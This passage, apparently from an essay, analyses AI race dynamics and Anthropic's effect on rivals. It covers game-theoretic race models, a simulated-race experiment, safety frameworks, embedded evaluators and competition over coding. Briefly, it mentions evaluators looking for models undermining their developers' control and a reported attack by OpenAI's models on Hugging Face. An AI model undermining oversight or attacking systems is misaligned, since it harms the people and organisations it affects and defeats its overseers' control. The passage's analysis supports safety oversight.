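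A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each have an enmity of 0.5, and both know that the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 1.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.7. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it nearly a 50% chance of a success worth 1, or almost 0.5 on average. Letting the leader win would give the follower an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.4 on average. So the follower lowers its safety, and the leader has to lower its own to stay ahead.

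This stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.6. The follower would then have to go down to 0.3 to win, which is worth 0.3 to it, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level is

*s* = (leader's capability − follower's capability) / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. In this case the chance of disaster is 40%. If both teams' enmity were 1, it would be 70%.

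Under this formula, a recruit lowers the chance of disaster by joining the leading team and raises it by joining a close second, whatever either team believes about safety. If a brilliant engineer adds 0.1 to the leader's capability, the gap widens and the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 20%. If he adds 0.1 to the follower's, the gap narrows and the chance rises to 60%.

The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, for races in which capability can range from 0 to 2.

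| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. But more teams can make it safer when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. If capability ranged up to 6 and enmity were 0.5, the risk would be 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

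Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that teams that know nothing about their own strength have less reason to cut corners than teams that discover they are in a close race. But this result depends partly on their model's rule that even the tiniest advantage wins. Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. When capabilities are public, some developers learn that they are far apart and compete less.

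### What if one team is more careful?

All the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have the same values, so it can't distinguish Anthropic from xAI. A small extension of the two-team case lets the teams' values differ. A team that fears disaster more than its rival does then has, in effect, lower enmity, because the worse it considers disaster, the better a rival's safe success looks by comparison. The leader's safety in this extension depends on the follower's enmity, since the follower decides whether to cut corners and overtake.

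Suppose the careful lab's enmity is 0.25, its rival's is 1, and the gap is again 0.3. If the careful lab leads, the rival forces it down to a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the careful lab is behind, it would rather let the rival win than reduce its own safety, so the rival can be completely safe and still win.

That result is not a good reason to choose an employer, because it holds only if the rival knows that the careful lab won't chase it and spends its comfortable lead on safety. But "better us than them" leaves out that a careful lab in the lead can be only as careful as the company in second place allows.

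### When helping the careful developer backfires

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) asked in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* which developer to help with cheaper computing power if the aim is to prevent a disaster. A safety hire faces a similar question, although a talented recruit is a different kind of help.

In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. If it spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, it gets

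performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*).

*A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results grow as spending increases. When *θ* is positive, more powerful systems are harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance, and its chance of avoiding disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*).

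Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, *θ* is 2, and a lab's *s* is 4, so its system is 80% likely to be safe. If the lab doubles its spending on both performance and safety, *s* falls to about 2.8 and the chance that its system is safe falls to 74%. A growing lab that keeps spending the same share of its resources on safety therefore becomes more dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues mainly define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer is much more careful than its competitor, helping the careful one is better than giving the same help to the other. If it is only somewhat more careful, helping it often makes a disaster more likely. If any developer can cause a disaster, helping the careful one isn't always the better choice, even when the difference in care is large.

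They also tried defining a careful developer as one that would suffer more from a disaster. Under many conditions, helping the *less* careful developer was then better. When the careful developer gets help, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to offset the added risk. Helping the less careful developer relieves some of that pressure, and the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to compete as its rival would.

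Suppose the careful lab has an 85% chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has a 70% chance, so the chance that both avoid one is 59.5%. Extra resources raise the careful lab's chance to 90%, but the rival hurries and its chance falls to 60%. The chance that both avoid a disaster is now 54%, even though the careful lab became safer.

With enough help, one developer can get so far ahead that nobody can realistically compete. It can then put its resources into safety, and in the model the chance of disaster falls towards zero. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying that result to moderate amounts of help, which can do harm. The result also assumes that developers don't want powerful AI sooner for its own sake. Amodei expects great benefits from AI, so he might not slow down as much as the model predicts.

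These findings come from computer calculations for many sets of assumptions, not from general proofs. In some, helping nobody was safest. The model also does not include a developer that cares only about safety. Anthropic's safety grade is slightly above OpenAI's but far above xAI's, so the same help to Anthropic could be good or bad depending on whether its main rival is OpenAI or xAI.

Better safety methods can also increase risk. Suppose every developer can release a weak model with a 5% risk of disaster or a strong one with a 30% risk, and all of them choose the weak one. A breakthrough then halves both risks. The strong model's 15% risk now seems tolerable, so developers release it, and the risk of disaster triples. If the breakthrough had cut the strong model's risk to 3%, everyone would have been safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft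 about races between states, uses the term *risk compensation* for taking more risk in response to better safety. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model by Trager and others, also warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

### Does one more competitor make the race worse?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every developer's AI reaches the market and that the least restricted one determines the risk of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, a developer that is more cautious than its rivals loses customers without making anyone safer, so every developer loosens its restrictions to match those of the one keenest to win.

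Polborn also finds that a race between two developers is the most dangerous kind. In his numerical example, the chance of catastrophe with *N* developers is

1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + *π*/*N*)/(*απ*)],

where *π* is the value of winning to the keenest developer, compared with a loss of 1 in a catastrophe. Here *α* measures how much a small advantage matters. If *π* is 0.1 and *α* is 30, a developer whose AI is 1% stronger than its only rival's wins about 57% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 42% with two developers, 39% with three and 32% with five. With more rivals, cutting one more corner is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe would be nearly as great a loss as before.

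On these assumptions, adding Anthropic to a race between OpenAI and Google would make the world slightly safer. Anthropic's caution would not contribute to this effect, provided that the company was no keener to win than the keener of the other two.

Polborn, with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, later reached a different conclusion about the number of firms in a race. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, split their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

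Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to hurt it more than help it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region". This could explain why people who sincerely fear AI keep building it.

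In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when it arrives if there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but more dangerous if there are many.

### Can caution spread?

The same model offers some support for the race to the top. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. But Anthropic made it harder for rivals to believe such a commitment when it dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models.

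A leader could also encourage caution by offering a trade. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up a dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether both would keep to the pact depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, studied how caution might spread by imitation. In their model, developers either always follow safety precautions or never do, and strategies that do well become more common. Skipping precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast but also gives it a probability *p* of losing everything.

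In this model, skipping precautions makes development *s* times as fast but leads to disaster with probability *p*. When the race is short and the prize large, everyone is better off if all developers are safe, as long as *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour tends to win out only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If *s* is 1.5, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe behaviour tends to spread even though it leaves everyone worse off.

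In the simulations, unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. The team suggested that persuading a small, well-connected minority might shift the whole population. Anthropic could be part of such a minority, since many other companies watch what it does. However, the simulations had between 100 and 1,024 developers, so they may describe AI startups better than three leading labs. The developers also did not differ in how much they valued safety.

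### Does falling behind make developers reckless?

Stafford and colleagues found that whether a follower cuts corners on safety depends on how hostile the rivals are and how large the gap is. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits until it can build the technology more safely. A capable and very hostile follower cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning. In that case the danger falls if the follower catches up, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a narrower gap between the top two means more danger.

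Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

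Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who finished ahead won another 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

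The main analysis covered 338 people and left out the first round.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Average share of unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and expected their willingness to gamble in a separate task to predict their choices. Neither prediction was correct. People did take more risks at 10%, a condition added later, but the difference was only about a third of a standard deviation.

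A rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development. In one analysis, the odds of that choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done the same, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. The *p*-value was 0.048, meaning a pattern at least this strong would appear nearly one time in twenty even if position made no difference. It rose to 0.11 when the analysis didn't account for each player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their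 original predictions failed, and that the patterns don't establish causes.

The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to gamble. Only winners could suffer a setback, so playing unsafe carried no risk for trailing players unless they caught up. An AI catastrophe would hurt the losers too, so a trailing lab might be more careful than these players were. Because every player had a rival, the experiment also can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

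If trailing does make developers reckless, a careful lab faces a problem whether it leads or trails. Managers at OpenAI may cut testing to catch up when Anthropic is ahead, and Anthropic's own managers may do the same when it is behind, perhaps telling themselves that the world needs a careful lab in front. The finding about rivals' moves is more encouraging, because it suggests that safe choices may encourage rivals to choose safely too. But the players saw each other's choices after every round, and labs can't see how long a competitor really spent on testing. Embedded evaluators who published their findings would bring labs closer to the experiment's conditions.

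### Which conclusions survive?

In these models, a race generally gets more dangerous when winning matters more, either because rivals are hostile or because a small advantage decides the outcome. A careful developer also tends to take more risks under competition than it would alone. Rules or agreements that make winning less important are therefore a more reliable way to reduce the danger than adding or strengthening a careful competitor, which helps in some models and does harm in others.

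The effects of an extra developer and of a lead both depend on how the race works, though a very large lead looks good in most of the models. As with the "better us than them" argument, it also matters a great deal whether only the first powerful AI can cause a catastrophe or any developer's can.

None of these results gives a realistic value for the guessed fifth, because nobody has fitted the models to data from real labs. The finding that moderate help can backfire is also discouraging for the alignment researcher. Jensen and colleagues halved one developer's computing costs in their examples, and a single recruit changes Anthropic's position far less than that.

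Unlike cheap computing, her work would go directly into safety. But Anthropic could respond by moving some of its own resources from safety to performance. If she does testing that the company would otherwise have paid someone else to do, her work may make Claude more powerful without making it any safer. She would do more good by finding dangers that nobody at Anthropic had planned to look for.

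## How rivals have responded to Anthropic

Amodei expects rivals to copy a careful lab's safety practices, while his critics expect them to speed up to compete with it. Since 2023 rivals have done both. They have usually matched Anthropic's products faster and more fully than its safety practices, though they often also had other reasons to act.

### How to recognise a response

If OpenAI publishes a safety policy two days after Anthropic publishes a similar one, OpenAI's staff can't have written it in that time, so they probably started for some other reason. If OpenAI publishes three months later, it has had time to copy Anthropic, but a scandal or a government request could also have prompted both companies.

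It helps to know an action's *lead time*, or how long it takes to prepare. A chief executive can endorse an idea online within an hour, and a company can change a price in a day. A company can bring a launch forward by a few weeks if the model is nearly ready, but training a new frontier model takes months.

The reasons companies give are also useful, especially those managers give staff privately, because in public a company may prefer to credit its own principles or the government rather than a competitor. But managers can exaggerate a rival's success to make their staff work harder.

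Comparing a rival's behavior before and after Anthropic's success can also help show whether Anthropic influenced it. If Google released a better coding model every four months both before and after, Anthropic probably didn't change Google's pace. If the gap shrank to two months, Anthropic might be the cause, but so might cheaper chips.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and its two main competitors later published policies with the same basic design. Each company listed dangerous abilities, planned to test for them as its models grew, and promised stronger safeguards for models that had them.

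| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Growth in effective computing between tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| If safeguards were not ready | Pause training of more powerful models | Don't release a model above "medium" risk, or develop one further above "high" | Pause work or take other precautions |

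"Effective computing" counts improvements in training methods as well as extra chips. OpenAI's policy was stricter than Anthropic's in some respects, since OpenAI promised more frequent tests and its policy covered AI's ability to persuade people. Google DeepMind's policy was the weakest of the three. The company called its framework exploratory and didn't expect to put it fully into practice until early 2025.

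OpenAI had enough time to copy Anthropic's safety policy in three months, but it had already said in October 2023 that it was writing one. The British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic develop the idea and was promoting it to other labs.

Governments probably had even more influence on the later frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce one. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month the promised frameworks were due. Anthropic's example may have influenced the content of the frameworks more than their timing, because it gave officials and rivals a detailed model to work from.

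Weak provisions can spread in the same way. In October 2024 Anthropic gave itself the option to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025.

The frameworks eventually affected launches. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological weapons, and in July OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI probably wasn't just copying Anthropic, because it had warned in February that its models were close to the relevant threshold. Both companies were probably responding to what their own models could do, although having a framework made those capabilities harder to ignore.

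### Nine hours in September

Rivals responded most quickly to Amodei's call to slow down, which he published at 10 a.m. Washington time on Saturday 12 September 2026. An hour later Musk quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct (times from Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

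Musk's response is the clearest. He had stayed out of previous calls from across the industry for a slowdown, but this time he replied within an hour, named Amodei and reversed his earlier position. Altman's case is less clear because he was already giving up something for safety, or at least claiming to. In an interview the day before the essay appeared, he had said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

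The rivals were all under pressure from elsewhere too. Coxon's resignation four days earlier had alarmed the public, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were asking the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules.

David Sacks, by then a former official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Both released stronger models within ten weeks. That doesn't prove they ignored Amodei's call, because he had not asked anyone to stop releasing models. They might also have moved even faster without it.

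On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested metric was *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

OpenAI went beyond repeating Amodei's ideas by adding a measure of its own, which came from Pachocki, the chief scientist who had warned in September against continuing at full speed. His involvement suggests that OpenAI had its own reasons for concern, though Anthropic's campaign probably made it easier to propose limits in public. OpenAI also released figures on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called "an excellent sign".

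### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's September essay also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", a phrase Amodei had used.

Anthropic took 33 days to begin embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI took 65. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its assessors.

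OpenAI's version was narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages on Slack. When employees contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance.

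Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that her team skipped a test. An assessor with an ordinary employee's access might hear about it at lunch or see a complaint on Slack. Under the pilot's rules, though, the engineer could speak to Apollo only with OpenAI's knowledge, and Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could verify it independently.

The programme still gives outsiders more than they usually get. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. METR will examine OpenAI's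 largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

It's hard to say how much of this was Anthropic's doing. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page accord called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. NPR notes that Altman made his pledge after details emerged of how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, which gave him a strong reason to invite outsiders in even if Anthropic had done nothing.

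Some of the work also began before Amodei's essay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, says that Apollo had spent the previous couple of months preparing for such a role. It also points out that researchers had long argued that testing only the finished model was not enough. Apollo and METR had both worked with OpenAI before.

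Altman's promise was almost certainly a response to Anthropic, because he endorsed the idea by name and repeated its wording. The Hugging Face attack, the accord and that earlier work probably influenced the programme itself as much as Anthropic did. Anthropic's example may have brought it forward by some months.

Copying this practice will do little good if embedded evaluators are ineffective. Karpf compares them with the supervisors governments place in banks, and argues that bank supervision works only because the law requires it. He thinks evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and so may be reluctant to upset a future employer. His argument applies to Anthropic's evaluators as well as OpenAI's.

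### Claude 3 and the contest over coding

Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini by some measures. Critics could reasonably see this as the point when the careful lab started to push the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks later, but that was too little time to plan and train a frontier model from scratch, and GPT-4 was already a year old and due for replacement. OpenAI also launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it was thinking at least as much about Google as about Anthropic. Claude 3 may have hurried the launch a little, but the timing is weak evidence that it did.

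The evidence about coding is much better. In February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs the result. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google followed with Gemini CLI in June. Two to four months is enough to build a tool around an existing model, so the timing is consistent with copying. But AI coding was not Anthropic's idea, since OpenAI had trained the model behind GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, in 2021.

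By 2026 OpenAI's managers were citing Anthropic as a reason to change their plans. At a company-wide meeting that March, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that "we are very much acting as if it's a code red", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had been spreading its effort across products such as a video generator, a web browser and new hardware. It would now cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers.

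OpenAI had already started to move in this direction. It had released a refreshed Codex app and a new model for professional work before the meeting, and Codex's weekly users had roughly quadrupled since January. Simo's speech is still good evidence that competition from Anthropic made OpenAI push harder into coding.

Google responded a month later. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* says that Google formed the team because people within DeepMind increasingly believed Anthropic's coding tools were better than their own. Google chose a former head of Gemini's pretraining to lead it. Co-founder Sergey Brin was personally involved and urged employees to use AI agents for complicated tasks, and Google tracked their use of coding tools on an internal leaderboard. A few months later The Information reported that Google was reorganising the team to change how it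 trained its models, again to catch up with Anthropic.

Both accounts of Google's plans rely on unnamed people inside the company. But they match what Simo told OpenAI's staff, and two large companies are unlikely to have both invented the same reason for reorganising.

By moving effort from other products to coding, these companies can speed up AI development even if their total number of chips stays the same. If OpenAI takes chips from its video generator and gives them to Codex, the better coding model can help with much of the work of building the next model, while a better video generator would do little to help. Brin regarded coding as a step towards AI that can improve itself. The team also wanted models that understood Google's own code, which meant training them on it, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*.

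Anthropic's success in coding is the clearest known case of a safety-conscious lab speeding up the race. It pushed two rivals towards the kind of AI most likely to accelerate everything else, and people at both companies cited Anthropic as the reason.

### Eight days in November

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on the index. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied that record.

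OpenAI followed Anthropic's new model with its own within eight days, but it already had that model when Anthropic launched. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), a Chinese report of 2 November, described OpenAI quietly testing GPT-6.2 Astra inside Codex. One user's bill showed that the new model had handled almost 20% of their requests. Evidence of Anthropic's next model had leaked the same weekend. The companies were working in parallel, and neither can have built its model in response to the other's launch.

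*Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI also priced GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI had time to change its price in response to Anthropic, and may have done so. In its launch announcement, OpenAI also compared the new model directly with Fable 5.2, saying that it scored 5.5 points higher on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost.

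OpenAI's matching discount looks like a response, though the company may have planned a cut anyway because its new model was more efficient. Even a price war has mixed effects on acceleration, because lower prices bring in customers but leave the labs with less money from each one to spend on chips. OpenAI may also have brought the launch forward by a few days, but nobody outside the company can tell.

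Comparing November with the earlier trend doesn't settle much either. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Its newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, scored 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the newsletter, so the record rose by at least five points, compared with a little over two at the usual rate. But scores jump when a company releases a model, so one large rise could be chance. AI has also been doing more of the research, and METR found in a November report that it had significantly sped up Anthropic's work, so the trend could have steepened without any extra pressure between labs.

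### What share is Anthropic's?

The November record gives a rough idea of Anthropic's direct effect on the frontier. If Claude had not existed and everyone else had behaved the same, the best score on Epoch's index would have reached that level about eight days later. In September the best score would have been the same without Claude, because OpenAI was ahead. So if Anthropic has sped up AI substantially, it must have done so mainly by changing what its rivals did.

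Other competitors have changed rivals' plans too, sometimes by the rivals' own account.

| When | Who reacted | To whom | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | Google | OpenAI | Declared a "code red" over ChatGPT |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Altman promised to "pull up some releases" |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Google | Declared a "code red" after Gemini 3 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Refocused on coding and business customers |
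| April 2026 | Google | Anthropic | Formed the coding strike team |

Anthropic caused two of the five reactions, both in 2026 and both about coding. These are only well-known cases, and some mattered far more than others, so two out of five is not an estimate of Anthropic's share of the pressure. ChatGPT probably did more to speed up AI than the other four events together. The table does show that OpenAI had strong competition without Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 had taken first place in the rankings shortly before Fable 5.2 came out. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compared that month's models from OpenAI and Anthropic with another new version of Gemini and several models from China.

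Some of the pace of AI development has little to do with any particular competitor. Chips get cheaper and faster each year, and researchers find better ways to use them. Even a lab with no rivals would benefit from both, although competition makes companies buy more chips and look harder for improvements.

An estimate of Anthropic's share needs three inputs, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose competition accounts for half the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic supplies two-fifths of that competition. Suppose also that if Anthropic disappeared, the remaining labs would replace half of the lost pressure by competing harder with each other. Anthropic's share of the pace is then

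1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 10%.

Without Anthropic, AI progress would be 10% slower, and dangerous AI that is now two years away would arrive almost three months later.

| Pace due to competition | Anthropic's part of the competition | Lost pressure that others don't replace | Anthropic's share of the pace | Extra time without Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2.5% | 19 days |
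| 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 10% | 2.7 months |
| 4/5 | 1/2 | All of it | 40% | 16 months |

The last row is hard to believe, because OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were alarming one another before Anthropic alarmed any of them. The first row may be about right for 2023, when Anthropic had few customers and ChatGPT had already started the rush. For 2026, the middle row seems closer. Anthropic was one of three leaders by then, and its largest effect was on coding, which now affects how fast every lab can build its next model.

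## Whether Anthropic has held back

If Anthropic accounts for roughly a tenth of the speed of AI progress, people who want it in front should ask what it does with its lead. A careful lab that gets ahead could pause to test its models and repair its safeguards. If it never pauses, the world gets much less safety benefit in exchange for a faster race.

The effect of holding back depends on what the lab holds back. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in March and keeps it from customers until June. It loses three months of sales, but its engineers can spend those months using the model to build the next one. Anthropic's capabilities grow more slowly only if it starts training later, puts fewer chips or people into the work, or keeps the new model from its own researchers.

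### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

Perrigo reports that Anthropic's staff were in awe of the first Claude when they finished it in the summer of 2022, but Amodei kept it for internal safety testing. He later said on a podcast, according to NDTV, that he had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he thought the race had begun anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. He said Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" by waiting, but that "probably the world gained a few months".

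About three months is a fair estimate of the delay if Claude would have set off the same rush that ChatGPT did. The value of those months is less clear. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, as Amodei argues, three months in 2022 were even less useful. Perrigo adds that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the danger, so the delay may also have made them notice it later.

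Keeping Claude off the market may not have kept it secret. Karen Hao, the journalist whose book Ellen draws on, has reported that OpenAI's staff heard Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that their managers then gave them a few weeks to launch one. They could meet that deadline because OpenAI already had a suitable model. If the rumour hurried OpenAI, Anthropic helped to start the race just by building Claude, and the world gained less time than Amodei thinks. But OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020 and would probably have launched a chatbot before long anyway.

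Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It also helped the company's reputation, because many people in AI safety saw it as a sign that Amodei put safety ahead of money and fame. But Amodei describes only holding back a product, and does not say that Anthropic delayed training its next model.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it would stay level with the leading labs or slightly behind them. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, has said he understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others in the safety community remembered hearing something similar. Some employees deny that the company ever made such a commitment.

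Anthropic's public writing was vaguer than what Moskovitz remembered. In its 2023 essay on AI safety, the company said it began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This described what Anthropic had done and made no promise about later models, though a hopeful reader could take it, together with the company's reluctance to publish capabilities research, as a policy of never going first. That same year, Anthropic pitched investors on a model far ahead of any then available, which is hard to reconcile with any intention to stay behind.

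The disagreement intensified in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and, by some measures, took the lead. People who remembered a promise thought Anthropic had broken it. One possible defence rests on the word "meaningfully". GPT-4 was a year old by then, and rival labs would not have learned much from a somewhat better model. This defence is reasonable for Claude 3, but it does not apply to Claude Fable 5.2, which set records.

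Both sides may be remembering honestly. Suppose a founder tells an investor in 2021, "We don't plan to be the ones who push this forward." The investor hears a commitment and invests partly because of it. The founder means only that this is the current plan, and changes the plan when ChatGPT changes the market. Neither has lied, but the investor has helped fund a frontier lab he might not have wanted.

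A recruit can avoid part of this problem by asking where the company has put an assurance in writing, but Anthropic has also changed its written commitments.

### How the promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to pause, with an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Later versions gave the company more room to continue.

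| Version | If safeguards are not ready | When Anthropic could continue anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models | In an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| October 2024 | Still a commitment to pause, but with more flexible rules | If another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own |
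| February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | In most circumstances |

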